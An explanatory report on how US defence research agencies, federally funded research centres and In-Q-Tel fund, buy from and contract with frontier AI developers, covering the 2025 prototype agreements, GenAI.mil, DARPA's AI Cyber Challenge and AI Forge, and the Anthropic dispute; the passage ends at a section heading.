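# Governance of partnerships between defence research agencies and frontier AI developers

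## What are these partnerships, and how did they come about?

Partnerships between defence research agencies and frontier AI developers are agreements in which a military or intelligence body funds, buys, tests or helps to shape AI models that private companies build. Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose models, which can draft a report, write software or work through a long task with little supervision. The American companies mentioned most often are OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Their main counterpart is the US Department of Defense (the Department), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

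Officials use the word "frontier" loosely. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, a May 2026 press release from the Department of War, lists eight "frontier" companies, including NVIDIA, best known for chips, and Oracle, best known for databases and cloud computing. Counting the Department's frontier partners therefore does not give the number of companies that train leading models.

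### What the money buys

Agencies and developers deal with each other in four main ways. One is research funding, in which an agency sets a problem and pays a company or university team to work on it. The result may be a proof of concept or a finding that the idea does not work. Nobody promises a usable product, and another organisation usually has to carry a good result into service.

When an agency buys a prototype, a company builds or adapts a trial system for a military task, and the agency learns whether it works there. A larger purchase may follow. American agencies often buy prototypes through an other transaction (OT) agreement, a legally binding deal outside most standard federal contracting rules. The best-known recent agreements, made in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, were for prototypes, according to contract papers that Biddle obtained through a freedom of information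 lawsuit (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

Buying a finished service is closer to subscribing to office software. The product already exists, the company sells access to it, and the two sides negotiate price, security and permitted uses.

Finally, public money can buy a stake in a company. The investor gets shares and some information about the company's affairs, but gets a product only if the deal also pays for specific work. In-Q-Tel (2024), which invests for American intelligence agencies, says its ordinary equity investments are $250,000 to $500,000, or up to $3 million when they include a programme of work. Those sums matter to a start-up but would make little difference to a company the size of OpenAI.

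A partnership can move from one kind of deal to another. OpenAI won a prototype award in June 2025. In August 2026 the Department of War opened a version of ChatGPT to its staff and called this "the adoption phase" of the partnership it had begun the year before.

### The American agencies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Department. The government created it after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. According to DARPA, its programme managers choose problems and pay outside teams to work on them through multi-year programmes, small exploratory awards and public challenges with prizes of up to $10 million.

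The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the Department's central AI office. Under a December 2021 memo, it took over from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Department had set up in 2018. Its head reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025, when another memo moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the 2018 centre, thought the move signalled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. Supporters replied that it would connect laboratory research with battlefield use. DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit now report to the same under secretary.

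Despite its new home, the CDAO does not fund research in the way DARPA does. Its stated mission is to speed up the Department's "adoption of data, analytics, and AI". When the CDAO (2025) announced the awards to the four developers, it said the money would go towards "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out the steps of a task as well as advising on them. Much of what is called research partnership with frontier developers is therefore the purchase of prototypes. The developer has already done the expensive research for commercial reasons, and the Department pays to find out how it can use the results.

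The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) looks for commercial technology that the armed forces could use and moves it quickly into trials. Ash Carter, defence secretary under President Obama, created it to represent the military in Silicon Valley. Its work can involve frontier developers indirectly. In January 2026 the unit helped launch a $100 million contest for software to direct swarms of drones. Toh and Ayoub (2026) report in *The Business of Military AI* that one successful entrant, a group led by the company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into instructions for machines. A contractor that builds another company's model into a military system is called an integrator. Palantir, a data analysis company, is the largest integrator in this field.

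In-Q-Tel is a non-profit investor that the CIA helped establish in 1999. In-Q-Tel (2026) likens its work to venture capital, with government agencies in place of private backers. It takes small, non-controlling stakes, often with the right to send an observer to board meetings.

Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) are research institutions that depend on federal money but are run by contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes their purpose as research that neither government nor the private sector can do as well alone. MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2023), a primer from an organisation that operates several of them, explains that a centre gets special access to government data, and in return must be free of conflicts of interest and may not compete for other work. A frontier developer could not easily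 accept those terms because it sells products in competition with other companies. The country's 41 centres spent $31.8 billion on research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it federal money, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, a federal statistical report. That total covers the whole government, not defence alone.

### From patron to customer

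For decades after Sputnik, defence agencies paid for much of the most advanced computing research in the United States, and civilian uses came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a House subcommittee that ARPANET, a defence project, laid the groundwork for the internet and that GPS was once purely military. He also cited the Manhattan Project (Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*). DARPA gives automated speech recognition and translation as further examples.

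By the late 1990s, technology had begun to flow from commercial companies to government rather than the other way round. According to a presentation to the National Academies, the CIA saw useful technology coming out of Silicon Valley start-ups that had no interest in government contracts, and it set up In-Q-Tel in response. With frontier AI, the flow is almost entirely from companies to government. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a consumer product in November 2022, and the Department responded with a task force that studied the technology for almost 18 months before endorsing further investment.

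The four awards of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, which the Department would reach only if it exercised every option. OpenAI alone had raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025, fifty times as much, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out at the time. DARPA's whole budget for fiscal 2026, which also covers battlefield medicine and robot vehicles, is $4.322 billion, about a ninth of that funding round.

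The Department is still a large buyer of technology. Its annual budget is about $1 trillion, and Toh and Ayoub list an Army contract with Palantir worth up to $10 billion and a cloud computing contract, shared among four companies, worth up to $9 billion. An integrator may well depend on military business, but a frontier developer with a large civilian market depends on it much less, which strengthens its bargaining position. When the Department funds research, it can choose the research question, but as a customer it chooses from what is on sale, and the seller may attach conditions.

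In September 2026 Michael told reporters that, regardless of any quarrel with a supplier, it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", because the industry leader changes from month to month. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael's remedy is to buy from several companies at once. That should protect the Department if one supplier falls behind or withdraws, but it would help less if several suppliers insisted on the same restriction, and it does not change who pays for the models.

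The government and AI developers each have their own reasons for working together. The government argues that service members should get frontier AI quickly because adversaries are building it too, and that the best systems are commercial. Asked about calls to slow AI development, the Department's top AI officer said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). OpenAI makes a related argument in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), saying that the people responsible for defending the country should have access to its tools. It presents the work as a continuation of earlier projects with DARPA and the CDAO. Anthropic also chose to supply the military, and its models were running deep inside military systems before the two sides fell out. It objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous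 lethal weapons.

### A short chronology

- **2017.** The Department launches Project Maven, a pilot with Google, Palantir and other companies to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite imagery. Google employees protest the following year, but the project survives and grows into a permanent programme.
- **January 2024.** OpenAI drops the blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, the company's own rules on what customers may do with its models. It keeps a ban on using them to develop weapons.
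- **June and July 2025.** The CDAO makes its four awards, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to OpenAI in June and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July.
- **December 2025.** The Department opens GenAI.mil, an AI portal for its own workforce, with Google's Gemini as the first model.
- **February 2026.** Talks between the Department and Anthropic over permitted uses break down. The Department goes on to name the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on national security grounds. The litigation has gone both ways: a district judge ruled against the Department in August, and an appeals court upheld a designation in September, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.
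- **May 2026.** The Department announces agreements to run AI on its classified networks with SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports give seven companies, because Oracle joined later on the day of the announcement, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted.
- **August 2026.** ChatGPT and xAI's Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil.

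### GenAI.mil

Most of the Department's staff encounter frontier models through the portal. It serves about three million military and civilian personnel and handles unclassified work. Its models are cleared for "Impact Level 5", which *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The May 2026 agreements concern separate networks, at levels 6 and 7, for secret and top secret material.

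Michael told Congress in May 2026 that 1.4 million people had used GenAI.mil in its first five months and had entered 65 million prompts. That is about 46 prompts per person, or roughly two a week, though the average combines heavy users with people who had only just joined. By September the Department counted more than two million users in a single week.

It is harder to tell how much the portal has changed the work. Michael's main example is the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers. Such orders run to more than 2,000 pages and previously took six to nine months. That is a striking difference, but the comparison covers only time and staff, not the quality of the order. One official with access to the portal was less impressed, telling Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a privately paid Claude subscription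 could match four hours on government systems. The same official complained of being unable to build agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) on GenAI.mil, although the Department had claimed in May that its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The official and the Department may have meant different things by "agents", or access may vary between offices.

### What each deal has to settle

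Every arrangement between an agency and a developer must settle questions of control, secrecy, export duties and safety, even though a chat portal for travel forms and a model on a top secret network pose very different risks. Control covers who owns the model, who may alter it and who decides what it may do. Secrecy covers how much the company can see of how its model is used once that use is classified, and how much the public can learn. Export duties arise because a model that a company adapts for defence may fall under rules on exporting military technology. Safety covers who must test the system before anyone relies on it, and who bears the losses if it fails.

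## How do DARPA, federally funded research centres and In-Q-Tel work with AI companies?

The government set up DARPA, the federally funded research centres and In-Q-Tel long before frontier AI developers existed, and designed them for partners that needed government money. Frontier developers do not need this money, so when DARPA or a government laboratory works with one, it usually borrows or installs a finished model, or asks the company's staff for advice. Most of the research money goes to other organisations.

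### How DARPA runs a programme

A DARPA programme starts with a programme manager, a scientist or engineer who joins the agency, usually for three to five years, and makes the case to its leadership for a problem to work on. By custom, programme managers answer a list of questions that George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s, drew up. These include what the project would achieve, how people do it today, what it will cost, and what midway and final "exams" would show that it had worked. Once the leadership approves a programme, the manager publishes a call for proposals, chooses teams with the help of reviewers and supervises their work.

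The exams become milestones in the contract. DARPA typically commits money for a first phase and keeps an option on the next, so it can drop a team without proving a breach of contract. The solicitation for the Cypher Forge programme (DARPA, 2026) sets separate intellectual property terms for a base phase and an optional second phase, and adds clauses on later production and arms export rules. Losing the second phase would matter a lot to a team whose salaries depend on it, but much less to a frontier developer.

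DARPA also limits the kind of research it funds. In a 2026 call for proposals, one of its offices asks for ideas that could radically change established practice, and DARPA excludes work that mainly produces "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of the art". Much of the work a developer does between one model and the next would not qualify, even if the results were valuable.

Defence contracts normally forbid contractors to release even unclassified information about a project without written approval, but they exempt fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Universities care a great deal about this exemption because their students and staff need publications, while a company that would rather keep its methods secret may not mind losing it.

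### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA relied mainly on prizes for the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. It asked teams to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. Its partner was ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, which is concerned about attacks on hospitals. According to *SoK* (2026), a research paper on the contest, 42 teams entered and seven reached the final.

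The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, the freely available code that much commercial and public infrastructure runs on. This let them score each system against known answers. Teams scored highest for producing good repairs quickly and for analysing bug reports correctly. Because the software was real, systems could also find flaws that the organisers had not planted.

Each of the seven finalists received $2 million for getting through the semifinal (DARPA, 2024). The top three in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H then added $1.4 million for teams that applied their systems to critical infrastructure software. Some entrants had also received money earlier. Trail of Bits, the New York security company that came second, had received a $1 million award from DARPA for the challenge (Trail of Bits, 2025).

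The frontier developers acted as suppliers and did not compete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support and each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). These credits totalled $1.05 million, compared with $22.5 million in prizes for the semifinal and final. Microsoft contributed cloud credits for the semifinal and expert advice throughout. A credit pays for the use of a model on the developer's own service, so the companies provided only what they would have sold to any customer.

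In the semifinal, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws (22) and repaired 25% (15). In the final a year later, they found 86% (54 of 63) and repaired 68% (43). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, which would have made the detection rate 77%, but corrected the number after a review. The systems also found 18 real flaws, in addition to the planted ones, and supplied 11 repairs for real flaws. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

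These results are good, but a flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a user who installs only one should expect to find fewer. It is also unclear how much of the year's improvement came from the teams, because commercial models improved a great deal between August 2024 and August 2025 and the two rounds used different challenges. The real flaws are perhaps more persuasive evidence, since every team found at least one.

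DARPA's terms required the finalists to release their systems under a recognised open-source licence. Four did so on the day of the results, and DARPA later confirmed that all seven had. But DARPA controlled when some of the evidence came out. Trail of Bits wrote after the final that competitors were still waiting for part of the contest data, and the release of some of *SoK*'s own materials depends on DARPA's timetable.

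Attackers can run the released code as easily as defenders can. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued that defenders gain more, because finding and repairing flaws by hand is slow and requires scarce skilled people. In 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the systems were already changing the search for flaws, and at far lower cost than Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a commercial model with strong hacking skills. The lower cost matters to the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, even if a newer model finds more flaws. But the licence covers only the teams' code, so anyone who runs it with a commercial model still needs the developer's permission and must pay to use the model.

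### AI Forge, the 2026 programme

In 2026 DARPA brought frontier developers into its AI Forge programme, and this time they helped choose the problems it would address. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and works closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body. Before the programme launched in June, eight frontier AI companies attended a workshop with more than fifteen chief AI officers from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities. The notice does not name the companies, so they may not be the same eight that signed the classified network agreements in May.

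The workshop produced a list of 15 research challenges in three areas. Interpretability research tries to make a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. AI control research looks for strong evidence that a model will stay within set bounds. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), says that many such problems get too little attention because they have no immediate commercial use. Matthew Marge, the programme manager, gave a second reason: companies have the large models and computing power, universities have the basic research and students, and some questions need both.

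AI Forge's funding goes to the universities. Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, invites proposals, and a Governing Council hears the best ones and picks the winners. Riverside then negotiates a 12-month subcontract with each winning university. In its notice, DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's website, gives a ceiling of $1.5 million for the first round. Teams use frontier models through the cloud and separately estimate how many credits they will need. A second year is not guaranteed, but universities can apply again in a later round.

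Everyone in the programme shares the results. GovSignals asks for a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone reuse and alter the code. DARPA told universities that could not accept shared intellectual property not to respond. The rules on people are stricter than those on code, as only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. By contrast, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge included Samsung Research and two South Korean universities.

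DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page tells companies that taking part will "expand national security credibility" and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". Verification here means checking that a model is fit for use, and the models will often be the companies' own. There is a reasonable case for involving the companies, because they know where existing methods fail and outside researchers can do little with a frontier model unless its developer gives them access. But a company also has an interest in steering research towards tests that its products are likely to pass. Open publication gives some protection because other researchers can examine the methods, but it does not help when a question is never chosen for study.

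The programme plans to revise the list every six months, so the official problem for a 12-month project will probably change before the project finishes. The revisions are this frequent because developers now release models less than a year apart, as Marge noted in a 2026 talk. It is too early to judge results. Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's first notice, but the GovSignals site lists no active projects or published outcomes.

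### Federally funded research centres

AI Forge does not admit staff from FFRDCs, although the government created these centres to do research on its behalf. The solicitation is for universities and military academies, and FFRDCs usually do a different kind of work, advising an agency for years at a time.

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, a federally funded research centre's special access covers both government and supplier data, some of it sensitive. These provisions are in section 35.017 of the older text, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, and in sections 35.401 to 35.409 of the rewritten *FAR Part 35* (2025).

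Each federally funded research centre works under a sponsoring agreement with one or more agencies. The agreement sets out the centre's mission, whether it may accept work from anyone else, and how it would close in an orderly way. It lasts at most five years, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows renewals of up to five years at a time after a review. The sponsor sets the agenda, pays for most of the work and can let the agreement lapse. Agencies tend to renew, and the rules encourage long relationships because a centre that might close every five years would struggle to hire good people.

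Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) are subject to rules on conflicts of interest and competition because they have access to suppliers' data, which may include the prices, designs and test results of competing companies. A centre must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It cannot compete for federal work, except for contracts to run an FFRDC. This ban need not extend to the parent organisation, so Carnegie Mellon University can compete for a contract that its own centre cannot.

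A company may legally run an FFRDC, and in theory a frontier developer could set one up as a separate unit. But if Google or OpenAI owned the unit and the Department asked it to compare Gemini with ChatGPT, nobody would have much reason to trust its answer.

The main defence centres do different kinds of work. RAND, which runs the National Defense Research Institute among others, analyses policy. MITRE specialises in systems engineering, which means making complicated systems work together. Lincoln Laboratory, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds and tests prototypes, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon studies software and cybersecurity. In February 2024, that institute and OpenAI published a joint paper on evaluating language models for cybersecurity, in which they argued that testers should set realistic tasks and not rely on factual questions.

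Such work gives the government a technical opinion from people who do not sell the model, which it cannot easily buy from a developer. However, the centre cannot force a company to open its model to inspection, and its advice does not bind the Department. How useful the advice is in a negotiation depends on how much access the company allows.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are also FFRDCs, but the Department of Energy sponsors them and oversees them through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. An AI company that works with them is not working for the Department of Defense, and its agreement with the CDAO does not cover the work.

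In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would install it together and that researchers at the other two weapons laboratories would share it. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said that threats to the country were becoming more complex and that the models would help with security and wider scientific work. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network, and by August it was running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). NNSA (2025) described the purpose as speeding up national security research.

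The relationship between Los Alamos and OpenAI is closer than the one in the AI Cyber Challenge. The contestants sent their questions to the developers' computers, whereas Los Alamos runs the model on a machine inside the laboratory. Its scientists choose what to ask the model and can use it without a connection to OpenAI. A dispute with OpenAI would not immediately end their access, unless the agreement allows OpenAI to withdraw the model.

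Laboratories that run OpenAI's models still depend on the company for newer ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running. That is not a long delay for a classified system, but a laboratory that wants to keep up has to install one model after another, with the developer's agreement each time.

In Anthropic's work with the NNSA, the government helps the company make a commercial product safer. A developer wants to stop its chatbot from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon, but the people who know which details are dangerous work for the government, and much of what they know is classified. Anthropic says the NNSA began testing its models for this risk in April 2024. In August 2025 the company announced a classifier, built with the NNSA and the national laboratories, which is a separate program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones.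 By Anthropic's account, the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. The company had started to use it on conversations with Claude.

That figure is hard to apply to daily use because almost every conversation about nuclear physics is innocent, so even a low rate of false alarms could flag far more students than weapon builders. The NNSA influenced how a widely used model behaves by contributing knowledge that Anthropic could not get elsewhere. It did so without buying the model or owning any part of the company.

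More such work is likely. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a research partnership with technology companies, includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to a 2026 DARPA programme announcement.

### In-Q-Tel's small stakes

In-Q-Tel buys shares in companies, but its government customers want the technology. According to Grey Dynamics' *In-Q-Tel*, an office inside the CIA called the In-Q-Tel Interface Center tells the firm what the agencies need. In-Q-Tel then looks for a young company whose commercial product comes close to meeting that need. It typically makes 12 to 15 investments a year.

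In-Q-Tel invests alongside ordinary venture capital firms. Many of its investments come with a work programme, which might pay for a company to adapt its product for a secure government network. In-Q-Tel can also lend money or take warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. According to an In-Q-Tel job notice, its staff negotiate the shares, technology licence and development money as a package. The company keeps its product and can sell it to anyone, while the agencies get a version that suits them sooner than they otherwise would.

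In-Q-Tel also gets information about the companies it invests in. Its board observer can take part in the directors' discussions but cannot vote. Where it has information rights instead, the company must send it agreed reports, usually about the company's finances. Either way, In-Q-Tel may learn early that a supplier is running out of cash or planning to drop a product that an agency relies on. It can warn the agency and try to persuade the founders, but it cannot overrule them.

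The CIA controls its arrangement with In-Q-Tel through a five-year charter and a contract that it renews annually. In-Q-Tel keeps its investment returns and uses them for its own purposes. A drawback of its independence is that employees and trustees can profit personally from the companies it picks. According to the encyclopedia entry *In-Q-Tel*, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that nearly half of the trustees in 2016 had a financial connection with a company it had funded. Conflict-of-interest rules would make it very difficult for an FFRDC to operate this way.

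In-Q-Tel is not publicly known to hold a stake in OpenAI, Google, xAI or Anthropic. It discloses most of its investments but not all, so an undisclosed stake is possible. Such a stake would make little sense, though, because the sums In-Q-Tel invests are too small to persuade a company of OpenAI's size to grant it a board observer seat. In-Q-Tel has had more effect on the firms around the frontier developers. It was an early investor in Palantir, and it backed Keyhole, a mapping company that Google bought in 2004 and turned into Google Earth.

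### Direct government stakes

The Department has recently begun to buy shares itself, in much larger amounts. It took a $400 million stake in a rare-earths producer in July 2025 and a $1 billion stake in the rocket motor business of L3Harris, a defence contractor, in April 2026, according to Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). These deals are meant to secure the supply of things the military already knows it needs, whereas In-Q-Tel invests to get new products early.

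It is not clear that every part of the Department has the legal power to take equity stakes. The Office of Strategic Capital has authority to make and guarantee loans to companies that matter to defence. In *Congress rejected Pentagon office’s equity power*, Mueller (2026) cites a person familiar with the process as saying that Congress has told the office it may not seek equity stakes. Congress did so by declining to pass proposals on the subject. The Department made its earlier investments under other existing authorities.

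In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to give the office that power and to limit it at the same time. The provision is part of the annual defence policy bill. DeHaven (2026), in *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio*, sets out the main terms:

- The office could invest only in critical minerals, materials and chemicals, and in batteries.
- It could supply at most 40% of the total equity investment in a company at the time, and no more than $500 million to any one company.
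- The Department could not own more than half of a company, and the office could not take board seats or any other voting role.
- After signing an outline of the terms, the office would have to brief Congress and wait 15 business days before completing a deal, or 30 if the investment was $50 million or more.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026) reported that the committee would authorise $250 million for the first year, which congressional appropriators would still have to approve. The L3Harris investment would have broken two of these rules, because rocket motors are not on the list and $1 billion is twice the limit for one company.

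A committee staff member told reporters that senators saw "some value in this tool" but disagreed about how much. The argument for it is that China dominates several basic industries, and that rebuilding them in the United States will take more than a decade. DeHaven, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, shares the concern about supply but thinks government ownership is the wrong response, because grants and purchase contracts are already available. Once the government owns shares in a company, it has an interest in the company's value and a reason to favour that company over competitors. DeHaven adds that the bill guards against foreign influence much more carefully than against investors with political connections at home.

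A coalition of groups from left and right made a related point in a letter of 10 November 2026, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes*. The coalition argued that when the Department next asked for money, members of Congress would have to work out whether it needed the goods or wanted to protect an investment. The two armed services committees were still negotiating the final bill then.

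Those objections would be at least as strong for AI. The Department chooses between competing models and can declare a supplier a security risk. If it held shares in one developer, every such decision about a rival would look suspect, even if it had no vote on the board. The Senate text would prevent this because AI is not on its list and all future Department stakes would have to go through the Office of Strategic Capital. But it would bind only the Department. By DeHaven's count, the administration has taken or announced stakes in more than 20 companies, and it has used several agencies to do so.

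## What do the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements require?

The CDAO ordered its 2025 prototypes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under a type of agreement that Congress intended partly for companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from more than 400 pages that Biddle obtained for the news site The Intercept, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government redacted many passages. The readable ones describe a closer relationship than a software sale, because the developers also agreed to advise the Department on its AI strategy.

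### The law behind the agreements

A standard defence contract includes many clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement, on matters such as accounting, patents, subcontractors and the government's right to cancel. An OT agreement starts without them. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the OpenAI entry in a commercial database of federal awards, lists two of the effects. OpenAI is exempt from the cost accounting standards, which govern how a contractor assigns its expenses to government work, and it does not need a plan for subcontracting to small businesses. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*) show the same exemptions.

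Without these exemptions, a company with mostly civilian customers would have to keep special accounts for a small part of its business. The awards are also fixed-price, so the Department does not reimburse the developer's costs.

In return, the two sides have to negotiate almost everything, including what counts as a finished prototype, when the Department pays, who holds rights in the data and software, and how either side can leave. A developer can refuse a term that would be compulsory in a standard contract. The Department can ask for unusual terms, such as advice on strategy, but no default clauses cover what its negotiators forget. Congress evidently thinks the trade-off worthwhile, since in 2017 it told the defence secretary to establish a preference for such agreements in research and prototyping where the circumstances suit them.

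The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, section 4022 of title 10, still sets some limits. A project must be directly relevant to making the Department's personnel more effective or improving its equipment. Officials must use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", and federal procurement ethics law applies. But the definition of a prototype is broad. It includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so trying an existing model on a military task qualifies.

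The law also restricts who can take part. A project usually qualifies because a "nontraditional defense contractor" does a significant share of the work. It can also qualify if a non-profit research institution takes that role, if all the main participants are small or nontraditional businesses, if private sources pay a third of the cost, or if a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the deal. A company of any size counts as nontraditional if it has not, for at least a year, worked on a defence contract subject to the full cost accounting standards. HigherGov classes all four awards as having significant nontraditional participation, though it lists Google and the other recipients as large businesses.

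Larger deals need more senior approval. The law counts the expected cost with every option included, so the four agreements, worth up to $200 million each, fall in the band between $100 million and $500 million. In that band, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that an OT agreement is essential to the project's success. The agency's senior procurement executive made this decision until December 2024, when Congress moved it down a level, six months before the OpenAI award. A single agreement for $800 million would still have needed the senior executive's approval and 30 days' notice to the congressional defence committees. Four competing companies would normally sign four agreements, and there is no sign that officials split the work to avoid these requirements.

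An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the company's records. A company with no other recent agreement that allows government audits is exempt, and the Department can waive the requirement if it explains its reasons to Congress first.

### From prototype to production

The law lets the Department give a company a production award without a new competition if officials chose the company competitively for the prototype and the company successfully completed it. This applies even if the original call for proposals did not mention production. If a project has several parts, the Department can move one of them into production while work on the rest continues.

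All four developers appear to meet the first condition, because HigherGov records their awards as competed, although it lists the number of bidders as "not applicable". The second condition is success, which the Department itself judges. A senior official must also find any production award above $100 million essential to "critical national security objectives" and notify Congress at the time. One of the officials who can make that finding, the under secretary for research and engineering, now oversees the CDAO, so the person responsible for the prototypes can also approve the purchases that follow.

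The argument for this shortcut is that a company that has spent two years adapting a product to military needs should not have to go through another competition while the armed forces wait for it. The drawback is that a newcomer with a better model may never get to bid, which matters in frontier AI because the lead changes hands so often. Having four developers under agreement reduces this risk because the Department can choose among them, but other developers may still not get to bid.

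In February 2026, the Department extended OpenAI's services to classified networks by amending the prototype agreement, without waiting for a production award. The legal label "prototype" therefore gives little indication of how widely the military is using a system.

### What the developers agreed to do

The Department's award notices covered both "warfighting and enterprise domains", but the first public descriptions of the work focused on office administration. OpenAI's statement, which The Washington Times quoted in June 2025, discussed how the Department could use frontier AI to "transform its administrative operations". A CDAO official told Breaking Defense that OpenAI would prototype agents, similar to virtual personal assistants, for mundane tasks that people were doing by hand.

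The agreements themselves are broader still. According to Biddle, all four developers committed to building prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible applications include logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and warfighting. The agreements leave the choice of projects for later, and the developers' work includes finding good uses. Anthropic said it would work with the Department to identify where frontier AI could have the most impact, and then develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning that it would train a model further on military data.

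Under all four agreements, the developers provide their best language models, comment on the Department's plans for adopting AI, and brief officials on how their models perform and what future ones may be able to do. The Department may in turn give them test data based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The stated aim is "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

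Engineers and policy experts from each company also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation. They help with "risk forecasting", which means predicting the dangers the next models might bring. Google has the extra duties of briefing the Department on how adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified sessions, and running seminars on responsible AI.

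An amendment that OpenAI signed later, on 27 February 2026, provides for its engineers to work with military units, helping government staff install and use the system. The engineers can go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world, and to "theatre components", which are closer to the fighting. Biddle does not report a similar clause for the other three developers, but the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks.

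The government wants this advice because the developers know things it does not. When the CDAO announced the awards, it described the companies as leaders both in building advanced models and in studying their benefits and risks. According to the agreements, early warning about coming models would also help the Department "avoid strategic surprise". The companies gave their own reasons. Anthropic argued that democracies must keep their technological lead to protect against authoritarian misuse of AI, and Kelly (2025), who runs Google's federal business, presented the award as part of a long collaboration with the Pentagon.

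A company that helps write a customer's AI strategy benefits if the strategy calls for more of its products. Unlike federally funded research centres, the developers are free to compete for those sales. With four rivals giving advice, the Department can check one company's claims against another's. This works less well on questions where all four have the same interest, such as how fast the military should adopt AI.

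Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told Biddle that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The text clearly requires close collaboration, but its purposes are less clear because the passages Biddle quotes list intelligence analysis and autonomous systems as fields of work without giving specific projects. Refining models for problems in "autonomous systems" could involve work on weapons or on a drone that carries supplies.

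### What the government blacked out

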